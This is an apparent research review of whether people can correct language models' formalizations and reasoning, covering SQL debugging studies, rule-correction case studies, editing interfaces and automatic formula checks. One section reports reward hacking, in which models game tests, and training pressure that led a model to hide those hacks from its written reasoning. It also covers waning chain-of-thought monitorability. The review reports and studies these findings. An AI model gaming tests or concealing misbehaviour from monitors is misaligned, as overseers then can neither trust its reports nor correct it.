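The most recent evidence comes from *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They gave 16 people complex queries, each with an error, and a description of what each query should do. Participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 as well as a search engine for up to three of the four tasks, and only the search engine for the other task.

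| | Search engine only | ChatGPT and search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 16 | 43 |
| Tasks completed | 5 | 32 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 1 | 23 |

ChatGPT helped the participants, but the model did better alone. Participants using ChatGPT correctly solved 72% of the tasks they completed and 53% of all the tasks they attempted. GPT-5.4 alone, given the same tasks ten times each, repaired 90% to 100% of the queries.

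One reason is that only about a quarter of participants' prompts asked the model to find or fix the error. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor information about the database's tables. Some participants deliberately withheld this information because they wanted a hint, not a solution. One professional left out the task description to avoid influencing how the model interpreted the query.

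There are good reasons to work like this, such as wanting to learn or to take responsibility for the result. The participants had at most 20 minutes per task, and half had less than a year's experience with SQL. They didn't review finished repairs by GPT-5.4, so the study doesn't measure how many of its mistakes they would have caught or how many of its correct repairs they would have broken.

The more accurate the model's own repairs are, the harder it is for that review to improve accuracy. If 90% of the repairs are correct, a reviewer who spoils 5% of the correct ones has to fix 45% of the wrong ones to break even. If 95% are correct, the same reviewer has to fix 95% of the wrong ones.

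### Correcting rules that many answers depend on

So far, each correction has affected one query or formula. But some formalizations describe a set of rules that the system reuses, so a single edit can improve or worsen many answers.

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) gives an example from robot planning. GPT-4 wrote formal descriptions of actions, including what each action requires and what it changes. For example, a robot must be holding a block to put it on the table, and the robot's hand is empty afterwards. A planner uses these descriptions to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

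GPT-4's descriptions of 41 actions contained 59 errors, only three of them syntax errors. For example, one description of picking up an object didn't account for something else being stacked on top of it. Graduate students who knew the formal language identified the errors. GPT-4 then edited the formal text in response to feedback in English, such as that food can no longer be picked up after the robot has mashed it.

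Correcting the 56 errors of meaning took 59 messages, because one correction had to be repeated and GPT-4 introduced a new error in two cases. The older GPT-3.5 failed to correct all of the errors and sometimes added new ones. So when a model carries out the edits, its mistakes also count toward f.

With the corrected descriptions, the planner solved 95% of 27 household tasks and all of 21 delivery tasks. GPT-4 without a planner solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. The researchers didn't run the planner with the uncorrected descriptions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of using a planner.

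*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, compares accuracy with and without human corrections for the AWS service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Language models translate the policy into rules and later translate each question and answer into the same formal vocabulary. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

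For a case study, they formalized an airline's refund policy and had people revise one version of the rules. One revision concerned an exception that the model had missed. In simplified form, two of the rules were:

1. (FlightOperated ∧ ¬PassengerTraveled) → ¬RefundEligible
2. DeniedBoarding → RefundEligible

Suppose the airline refuses to let a passenger board a flight that then departs. The first rule excludes a refund and the second grants one, so the solver reports that the situation is impossible. The policy itself is consistent on this point, because a later part lists exceptions to the general rule. A reviewer can fix this by adding "and the airline did not deny boarding" to the conditions of the first rule.

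Other corrections required deciding what the policy meant. It says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but not whether this includes people who took the delayed flight.

The researchers tested both versions on 62 statements and question-answer pairs, of which 44 followed from the policy and 18 did not.

| | Unrevised rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 44 | 11 | 20 |
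| Other answers wrongly approved, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Classified correctly, out of 62 | 27 (43.6%) | 38 (61.3%) |

This is the most direct evidence that human corrections to formal rules can improve a solver-based system's final accuracy. The researchers ran the solver on the rules before and after people changed them, and counted the correct results each time.

However, this gain was measured on a single policy, and the revision took several person-hours. The people who revised the rules ran some of the tests as they worked, and only about a third were new to them. They may have fixed the problems those tests revealed and missed others, so the gain could be smaller on new questions.

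The revised system still approved fewer than half of the correct answers. Approving everything would have classified 44 of the 62 items correctly (71%), but would have let through all 18 that the system should have stopped. A company that wants to avoid false promises to customers may care more about the drop from two wrong approvals to none than about overall accuracy, though two cases are too few to estimate the improvement.

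### The missing trial

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared a solver's final answers on a benchmark such as FOLIO before and after people corrected the first-order logic formulas. The AWS case study comes close, but it tested only one set of rules, not a range of problems and reviewers.

Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, measured how much AI tools help people formalize, not how much people improve an AI's formalizations. Seven people formalized mathematical statements and proofs in Lean, with and without the tools. Access to the tools raised the probability of a correct formalization by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50).

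In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts guided ChatGPT as it translated a simple counting program between two systems for simulating human thought. All 12 attempts eventually worked, but the experts kept guiding each one until it did. The study also didn't compare these results with those of a model that tried again without expert feedback.

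A trial of corrections to first-order logic would need to record the formulas and the solver's answer before and after each review, so that researchers could calculate d, c and f separately. They would also need to compare the formulas with correct references to measure translation accuracy as well as final accuracy.

The reviewers should see formalizations from a current model with its natural rate of errors, rather than mostly planted errors as in the school arithmetic experiment. The researchers would also need a corrected answer key, since some of FOLIO's original answers were wrong.

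It also matters whether reviewers see the solver's answer before they edit. Someone who thinks Dana should get a bonus may keep changing the formulas until the solver gives that answer. If the reviewer is right about Dana, final accuracy rises, but the improvement comes from the reviewer's own reasoning and not from checking the translation. Researchers could detect this by asking questions the reviewer hasn't seen about the same premises, such as whether Sam gets a bonus.

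Several comparisons would help to interpret the result. The baseline is accuracy with the unedited formulas. One group of people could answer the questions without seeing any formulas, to test whether people need the formal step at all. Another group could edit a chain of thought, to test whether formulas are easier to correct than ordinary language. The model should also retry the translation, since a retry may fix as many errors as a person would, in less time.

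Finally, the trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose review changes 8% of all answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, a net gain of five percentage points. Researchers would need about 340 reviewed problems to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, assuming all the reviews were independent. Reviews by the same person are not independent, so the trial would need more problems than that, spread over many reviewers.

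## Does editing reasoning in ordinary language work as well?

A reviewer can also correct a sentence in a chain of thought, without knowing any formal logic. But while a solver recomputes the answer from the edited formulas, a language model writes a new continuation from the edited reasoning and may ignore the edit.

### What a model does with an edited sentence

Suppose a model answers the question about Dana in words:

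1. Everyone who gets a bonus is a nurse who works nights.
2. Dana doesn't work weekends, so she works nights.
3. That doesn't settle whether she gets a bonus, so the answer is Unknown.

A reviewer changes the first sentence to "Every nurse who works nights gets a bonus", which makes the third sentence wrong. If the reviewer leaves the third sentence in, the model may repeat it. If the reviewer deletes it, the model has to write a new ending, which will probably be right but isn't guaranteed to be. With formulas, the same correction makes the solver answer True every time.

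The reason is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. The probability that it continues a text x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ is

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Here x contains the question and the edited reasoning. An edit changes x and therefore the probabilities, but the old, wrong continuation may still be likely.

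In early tests for *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the model could write the same wrong third and fourth steps even after someone had corrected the second. Something similar happens in ordinary chats, when a model agrees that it made a mistake and then repeats it.

To explain this, they prove that if a model's own unfinished text is fed back to it, the model continues with the same probabilities as if it had never stopped. The proof applies only to unedited text, so experiments are needed to measure how much an edit changes the probabilities.

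Zhou and colleagues warn that their method makes models more likely to follow a wrong correction and invent a justification for it. By contrast, a model that can ignore corrections, even good ones, would protect the answer from a careless reviewer's mistakes when it ignores those too.

### How Deep Interaction passes on a correction

Deep Interaction, their method, reworks the edited text before the model sees it:

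1. The user edits the model's written solution directly, as in a document with tracked changes.
2. A program compares the two versions and splits the solution into the text before, inside and after the edit.
3. In the text before the edit, the program cuts filler such as "to solve this" and masks the numbers.
4. It puts double asterisks around the edited text to make it stand out.
5. It deletes the text after the edit, except for any section headings, because later steps often build on the earlier mistake.
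6. A second language model condenses the result into a short prompt.
7. The main model receives this prompt with the original question and solves the problem again.

Masking the numbers is meant to stop the model from repeating figures from its training or its first answer. The researchers also trained a small model to do the condensing. To produce its training examples, a program kept simplifying an edited solution as long as a model could still solve the problem with it, and stopped after three failures in a row.

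This processing makes it harder to ensure that an edit changes what it should and nothing else, which is the last of the four conditions for a correctable step. The main model never receives the user's edited solution itself, and the condensing model might drop part of the correction. The main model then writes a whole new solution, so the user has to recheck even the steps that were already right.

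### How often the corrections worked

Zhou and colleagues compared Deep Interaction with dialogue, in which the user points out the mistake in a follow-up message. Their main model was Qwen-VL-Max, which can read images as well as text. The problems came from ScienceQA, which has relatively easy science questions; Gaokao-MM, based on China's university entrance exam; and STEM20K, a new set of 20,000 harder questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

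The table shows the share of problems solved before any correction and with a limit of one or four rounds of correction. A problem counted as solved if both the answer and the reasoning were right in at least one of two runs.

| Problems | No correction | Dialogue, one round | Deep Interaction, one round | Dialogue, four rounds | Deep Interaction, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89.1% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
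| Gaokao-MM | 68.0% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| STEM20K | 54.2% | 65.2% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim is that correction success improved by over 25%, which is a relative gain. In STEM20K's mathematics questions, for example, the share of corrections that led to the right result for the targeted step rose from 55% to 72%, a gain of 17 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. The gains were 11 to 13 points with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, all now old models.

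Even with Deep Interaction, 28% to 37% of the corrections on STEM20K failed, depending on the subject. A solver always uses the edited formula, so a solver-based system has no direct equivalent of this failure rate. None of the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared used a solver.

Deep Interaction also used about 40% fewer tokens than dialogue. Part of the saving comes from the baseline, which sent the model the full conversation each time. The count also leaves out problems that were never solved.

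The processing seems to matter more than the editing. On Gaokao-MM, correction success fell by 23% without the text processing and by 18% without the condensing model, but by only 11% when the researchers replaced the editing with three rounds of chat history. An interface that just lets people edit the reasoning and asks the model to continue would therefore probably do much worse than Deep Interaction.

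In another test, all the methods started at 81.6%. In the next round, Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, reached 88.7%, and Deep Interaction reached 91.8%. Most of the gain was therefore possible without outside correction.

### Who made the corrections?

In the large experiments, a language-model program called QAgent did most of the correcting and judging. It compared each solution with a reference solution, decided whether the solution was right and, if it wasn't, wrote feedback for the next attempt.

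The researchers had tested 400 problems by hand before they built QAgent. They later compared QAgent with university students on 200 difficult problems that the model had first gotten wrong. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 right solutions and QAgent's to 150. (QAgent's total rose by exactly 50 in each of the last three rounds, so the researchers may have selected the problems by how many rounds QAgent needed.)

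QAgent also detected wrong solutions fairly well. In a sample of 400 STEM20K questions, people found 189 wrong solutions. QAgent caught 177 of them and wrongly flagged 12 others.

But the students worked only on problems with wrong answers, and QAgent had the reference solutions. Like the tests of nl2spec and the simulated-user tests of STEPS, these experiments therefore measure how well a system acts on informed corrections, not how much its answers would improve if a reviewer had to find the errors. QAgent could also reveal more of the solution than a person who has only noticed a mistake.

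Corrections in ordinary language only sometimes carry over to similar problems. When the researchers changed the details of a problem after a successful correction, the model solved the new version 59% of the time with Deep Interaction and 27% with dialogue. In a solver-based system, a reviewer who corrects the premise about bonuses corrects it for Sam and everyone else.

### Feeling in control and getting more answers right

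People often like interfaces that let them inspect and steer a model's reasoning, but that doesn't mean they correct more errors with them. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) measured both how much people liked such an interface and how well they corrected errors with it.

Schröppel's system has a model write its solution in self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and an intermediate result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the parts it depends on. If a user gives feedback on a faulty step, the model keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest.

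The new format did not make the model less accurate. On school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B got 95.9% right with the new format and 95.3% with an ordinary chain of thought, though solutions in the new format were about three times as long. The equal performance reported in the paper refers to the model working alone, before anyone reviews its answers.

In an online experiment, 80 people each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, and gave feedback on any they thought were wrong. One group saw the new format and the other saw an ordinary chain of thought.

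| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Success in correcting wrong solutions | 36% | 60% |

The participants found the new format significantly easier and more useful. They did somewhat worse with it at judging and correcting solutions, but not significantly so. The last row includes only people who recognized at least one error, which was 13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with the ordinary one. Nearly two thirds of the people using the new format therefore accepted both wrong solutions.

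Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have canceled out the benefit of the structure. Structure can help, since students found more planted errors with interactive formats in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. But users' ratings are not good evidence that it has helped.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system that displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before the model writes its answer. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the parts of the tree it came from. An early version asked users to confirm every part, but they quickly lost patience with long trees. Hippo now stops only where the model needs more information from the user.

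Sixteen people compared Hippo with a simpler interface that also let them edit the reasoning. With Hippo, they reported significantly more control, better awareness of the model's assumptions, and more confidence in their final decisions. The tasks were decisions with trade-offs and no single right answer, so the study could not measure accuracy.

A sense of control matters more for such decisions than for a logic puzzle. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go for spring break. If they delete the beach destinations from the tree, the edit is right because they want it. In Dana's case, whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on what the reviewer wants.

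In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe ReasonDiag, a tool designed to help people find errors, not correct them. Before building it, they surveyed nine people who often use reasoning models. Several found the chains of thought too long and repetitive or couldn't connect conclusions to their premises.

ReasonDiag splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to work out which ones depend on which. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses Z3 to check whether each step follows from its premises. Its diagrams show the results and how an error spreads through later steps.

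In one of their examples, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from that premise, so it passes a logical check, but the launch was in 1990. A web search can catch the wrong date.

In interviews, 16 participants indicated that ReasonDiag helped them understand the reasoning and trace errors to their causes. Because the system doesn't correct errors, the study doesn't show whether users would get more right answers.

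### What written reasoning leaves out

A reviewer can correct only the steps that a model writes down, and models sometimes leave out things they did that affected their answers. An accident at Google showed how training can make such omissions more common. It involved reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work.

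Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the training run. But features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

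If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run without this penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product. In an earlier experiment, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues also found that strong pressure on a model's reasoning could hide misbehavior without ending it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

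According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's written reasoning can reveal far more misbehavior than looking only at its actions and outputs. But written reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the Astra model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than that of earlier models.

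In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect this trend to continue as models become more capable. They studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less revealing.

Language models get better at solving problems without writing any reasoning as they get better at predicting text. This matters for editing as well as monitoring, because a model that doesn't need the written steps can ignore an edit to them.

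The other is a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. In earlier tests by OpenAI, models were surprisingly bad at this, and more training after the initial stage made them worse. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common form of such training, can also make them better. The ability also varies between different companies' models. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a chain of thought reveals.

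Most of this evidence is about misbehavior. Hiding a misreading of the premise about Dana's bonus wouldn't benefit the model, so its chain of thought may reveal mistakes like this more reliably than it reveals shortcuts. The reviewer still can't tell from the text alone whether it contains everything that influenced the answer.

### Advantages of ordinary language

For many reviewers, ordinary language is the only practical option. The participants in Schröppel's experiment needed only fluent English and a high school education, whereas a reviewer of Dana's formulas has to know what ∀ and → mean. Reviewers can also write corrections in their own words, without learning a grammar or checking a glossary.

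A language model can also handle looser writing than a solver can. If a reviewer types "Dana works nihgts", the model will almost certainly interpret it correctly, but the same typo in a formula would stop the solver's proof.

Models can also supply background knowledge that the text leaves out. In the FOLIO problem about the most medals in Tokyo, a model reasoning in words can connect the city with the last summer Olympics itself, and a reviewer can judge that connection without knowing how to write it as a formal rule. (A model can also supply false background knowledge, such as the wrong launch year for Hubble.)

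Ordinary language also covers questions that are hard to put into formulas. Deep Interaction handled exam questions with diagrams and photographs, though neither it nor dialogue did much to correct mistakes that came from misreading an image. Formalizing the question about spring break would require defining "crowded" for every beach and deciding how much extra travel time a quiet one is worth. With Hippo, a traveler can add "I don't like crowds" to the reasoning and see whether the suggestions improve.

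## Can automatic checks replace the reviewer, or show the reviewer where to look?

Automatic checks can save the reviewer work by confirming some formulas, so that nobody has to read them, or by flagging the ones most likely to be wrong. The checks that need the least computation catch only mistakes in form. Checks for mistakes in meaning catch more, but most of them use a language model to reread the text, and the model may misread a sentence the same way twice.

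### Error messages and source phrases

The most basic check is the solver's error message, which Logic-LM passed back to the language model so it could repair the formalization. This happens only when the formalization fails to run, so it would miss Dana's reversed "if", which still runs.

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, add a check for invented content. Before the solver runs, their system tries to trace each extracted fact and constraint to a phrase in the problem. If a model added GetsBonus(dana) to the premises, the check should find no support for it in the text. But a formula can be traced to the right sentence and still misstate it. The formula with the mistaken "and" in Dana's first premise uses only words from that premise, so it could pass the check.

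### Comparing a repair with the text

A repair can add a new mistake. Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2024), in *Logic-LM++*, give an example from FOLIO in which the first version translated "No young person teaches" correctly:

¬∃x (Young(x) ∧ Teach(x))

Another line contained a syntax error, so the solver stopped. The model fixed that line but also rewrote the correct premise:

∀x (Young(x) → Teach(x))

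This means that all young people teach. The formalization now ran, and the system gave a wrong answer.

Logic-LM++ therefore compares each repair with the version before it. A language model sees the problem and both versions and judges which is closer in meaning to the text. If the new version is no better, the system goes back to the old one. (The check isn't perfect even in the paper's own example, where the conclusion of the "correct" version doesn't match the question printed with it, unless that is a misprint.)

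The table shows final accuracy with GPT-4.

| Problems | Logic-LM | Logic-LM++ |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| ProofWriter | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Law school admission puzzles | 43.0% | 46.3% |

The gain on FOLIO is 12 of 204 questions. The share of formalizations that ran hardly changed (85.8% before, 86.7% after), while accuracy on those that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from better translations. The comparison may not explain all of the gain, because Kirtania and colleagues also replaced the worked examples in the repair prompt with the problem text.

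The comparison only chooses between two versions, so if both contain the reversed "if", either choice is wrong. A formalization that runs the first time never reaches the comparison, because repairs still start only after a failure to run.

### Testing formulas on concrete cases

It is often easier to say whether a rule allows a particular situation than to write the rule in logic. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, use this to test formulas that run. Their method works as follows:

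1. A language model writes the formalization, with the English condition next to each formula.
2. For each condition, the model describes one case that the condition allows and one that it rules out, and translates both cases into logic.
3. The solver checks that the allowed case is consistent with the formula and that the other case contradicts it.
4. If a test fails, the model looks for the mistake in the formula, the definitions or the case itself, and tries again.

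The system marks an answer as verified only if every test passes and the formalization meets some basic requirements, such as singling out one answer.

For Dana's first premise, "Every nurse who works nights gets a bonus", the model might write two cases about Ann, a nurse who works nights. The premise allows the case where she gets a bonus and rules out the case where she doesn't. The table adds a third case, also allowed, where Ben is a nurse who doesn't work nights and gets no bonus.

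| First premise as formalized | Ann gets a bonus (should be possible) | Ann gets no bonus (should be impossible) | Ben gets no bonus (should be possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Reversed "if" | Possible | Possible (wrong) | Possible |
| "And" in place of "if" | Possible | Impossible | Impossible (wrong) |
| Condition about nights dropped | Possible | Impossible | Impossible (wrong) |

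The two cases about Ann expose the reversed "if" but not the other two mistakes. Those appear only with a case like Ben's, and the method uses just one allowed case per condition. It also doesn't test for a premise the model left out, because it takes its cases from the conditions listed in the formalization.

With GPT-4, the method had the following results.

| Problems | Accuracy on all problems | Share verified | Accuracy on verified problems |
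|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission puzzles | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute every wrong answer in the last column to a faulty answer key. After their corrections, the method's precision (its accuracy on verified problems) was 100% throughout. For the law school puzzles, they confirmed the corrections against the original test. But the method verified only about 50 problems in each of the two hardest collections, and zero errors in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

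A reviewer who trusted the verified answers would still have to check the other three quarters of FOLIO. About 75% of those answers were right, so a failed verification is a reason to check an answer but doesn't prove it wrong. In a sample of failed verifications, the formalization alone was wrong in 53% of cases, the test case alone in 10%, and both in 23%. In the rest, the formalization didn't meet the basic requirements.

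The older GPT-3.5 produced a few wrong answers that passed the tests. In one, the model treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property in its formalization, and no test case described someone who was only one of the two. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test case, so the test passed.

### Checking each step of a chain of thought

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply formal checks to reasoning that a model has already written in ordinary language. Their system goes through the chain of thought one step at a time:

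1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts anything established so far.
3. If it doesn't, the solver checks whether the formula already follows.
4. If it doesn't follow, a language model looks for premises in the text or in common knowledge that would support it.
5. The solver checks that these premises are consistent with the earlier ones and that the step now follows.

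A step fails if the model can't translate it, if it contradicts earlier statements, or if the system finds no sufficient premises. The premises appear in English, so a person can judge them without reading formal logic.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. To support it, the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. An upper limit of 18 leaves open whether he is 15 or younger, so Feng and colleagues are wrong to write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise. The solver would find that statement unsupported, and the model would start looking for another premise.

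That search is a weak point because it looks for something that makes the step provable. In an optional second check, a language model judges whether each premise is acceptable. For questions about tax law, it accepted only 84% of the premises from common knowledge.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers whose reasoning passed were more often right than answers overall:

| Problems | Share that passed | Accuracy of those that passed | Accuracy overall |
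|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the checks is useful evidence on ProofWriter but adds little on the biomedical questions. The system can also send its error reports back to the model so the model can revise its reasoning. On ProofWriter, this raised the share of reasoning that passed from 45.2% to 60.1%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

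### When the check repeats the translator's mistake

All of these methods except the solver's error messages and the search for source phrases rely on a language model to interpret the English, often the same model that wrote the formula. If that model misreads "unless" as "if", it may repeat the mistake in the formula, the test cases and its verdict on a repair.

Suppose 20 of 100 formulas are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors. If its mistakes are independent of the translator's, two wrong formulas get through. But if 8 of the 20 come from a misreading that the check repeats, it misses those 8 and about one of the other 12, so about nine get through.

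Translating a formula back into English doesn't solve this. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett try this on two Texas legal codes. A model formalizes a statement, translates the formula back into English and formalizes that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the disagreement helps to locate the faulty translation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a wrong formula can be translated accurately into English and back. In the Dana example, the formula with the mistaken "and" becomes "Everyone is a nurse, works nights and gets a bonus", which leads to the same wrong formula.

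Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often this happens in *FOL-Proof*. They took correct formulas from ProofWriter, changed each in one place, and ran an adapted version of the round-trip check with a small model. The check accepted 90% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the wrong ones.

Their own system checks formulas against the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules for analyzing English sentences, instead of using a language model for comparison. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, fixed rules turn them into logic, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the search is incomplete or the sentence has a structure the rules don't cover, the system reports the result as undecided.

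This system correctly judged all 2,000 deliberately difficult pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which had the wrong formula. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones, about the same as the programmers who judged conditions in code. The language-model judges were small models from 2024, and a current large model would probably do better.

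A grammar-based check can also miss errors. According to the reference answers, the system wrongly approved ten of 3,000 formulas written by language models. Five of these turned "Some A is not P" into "No A is P", a reading that the grammar allows but English speakers rarely intend. The other five involved genuine ambiguities.

The stricter check also leaves many questions unanswered. In Clark and Katz's test, a solver answered a question only if the system had approved every formula in the problem. Its answers were all right, but they covered only 25.5% of ProofWriter, 70.2% of RuleTaker and 56.7% of PrOntoQA. These collections use simple, regular English, and the rules needed adjusting for each one. FOLIO's sentences are more varied, so the system would probably decide fewer of them.

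Its reports can help a model correct rejected formulas. Of 500 such formulas, a model corrected 4.8% when only told to try again, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when also shown the closest readings as formulas. In the last case, the model's task was mostly to adopt a formula that the grammar had already supplied.

### Sending the doubtful formulas to the reviewer first

A check that is too unreliable to approve formulas on its own can still help set the order in which a person reviews them. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello and colleagues had a language model judge each formula against its sentence and glossary. The model answered "yes" if the formula was right, "no" if it was wrong, and "?" if it was unsure or the sentence was ambiguous. For "no" and "?", it also wrote a replacement. A person would then review any unreadable outputs first, followed by the "?", "no" and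 "yes" cases, in that order.

The number of entries to review fell sharply with the strongest model, Gemma 4. The table shows the share of entries a person has to review before 90% of the collection is correct.

| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and replacements, doubtful cases first | 20% | 5% |

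If 1,000 formalizations have FOLIO's error rate, 575 are right, and reaching 900 means fixing 325 more. In random order, 42.5% of the formalizations reviewed need fixing, so a person would have to review about 765 (325 / 0.425). With Gemma's help, about 200 reviews are enough, which saves about 565 reviews, or 47 hours at five minutes each. Part of the saving comes from Gemma's replacements, which correct some formulas before anyone looks at them.

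The "yes" cases made up about half of each collection, and over 97% of them were right. In the example, if nobody read the 500 "yes" cases, up to 15 wrong formalizations would remain among them.

The results depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini's best setup of this kind, a person had to review about 46% of FOLIO. Prompts that told the model to be skeptical and a checklist of separate criteria both made the review order worse. Reviewing the longest sentences first, without any verdicts, was much less effective.

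Automatic replacement can also introduce errors into correct formulas. On the control set of textbook exercises, where every formula started out correct, the three models introduced errors into at most 5% of them. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the method on a small sample before using it on new data.

In a pipeline like Logic-LM, the formulas come from a language model rather than an existing collection. The researchers also tested this case by having each model translate the sentences itself and then judge its own translations. Gemma's best setup needed 23% of FOLIO reviewed to reach 90% correct, only slightly more than with the original formulas. To reach 95%, however, it needed 61%, compared with 35% for the original formulas. A model that misreads a sentence while translating it may approve its own mistake, so a person would review that formula among the last.

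### What if the reviewer makes mistakes?

All of these figures assume a perfect reviewer, simulated by a program that replaced each formula it reached with the correct one.

Suppose instead that only 80% of the formalizations are right after review. In the guided order, 160 of the 200 reviewed formalizations are then right, as are about 700 of the other 800, for a total of 86% instead of 90%. In random order, 612 of the 765 reviewed formalizations are right, as are about 135 of the other 235, for a total of 75%. The guided order loses less because the imperfect reviewer handles fewer formalizations. But the doubtful ones are probably harder to judge, so the reviewer may do worse on them.

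The break-even condition for human review also supports this order. Averaged over the three models and three collections, accuracy after the models' replacements was 28% for the "?" cases and 51% for the "no" cases. Review therefore raises accuracy if the share of errors the reviewer repairs is more than 0.4 times the share of right answers the reviewer spoils in the "?" cases, and more than 1.1 times in the "no" cases. For Gemma's "yes" cases, where accuracy was 97%, it has to be more than 32 times.

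The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier break-even example, with a ratio of 11.2, would improve accuracy in the doubtful groups and reduce it in the "yes" group. Skipping the "yes" cases would therefore save this reviewer time and make the results more accurate.

### Reviewing rules taken from documents

People already review machine-written rules in a commercial product, an AWS service that checks chatbot answers against company policies. An and colleagues describe how the service helps users with this review. The number of rules alone makes the review hard, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

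The service automatically scans for unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Users can read the rules as formulas or as structured English, which comes from fixed templates so that a language model can't change the meaning. They can then edit a rule themselves or describe the problem in words and have a model fix it.

Users can also test the rules by writing their own questions with the expected results, or by having the solver generate cases from the rules. The second option reverses the method of testing formulas on cases written by a model. The solver works out what the rules imply, and a person who knows the policy decides whether that is right. With the mistaken "and" in Dana's first premise, a generated case could show that the rules imply everyone has a bonus, which a payroll clerk would recognize as wrong without reading any logic.

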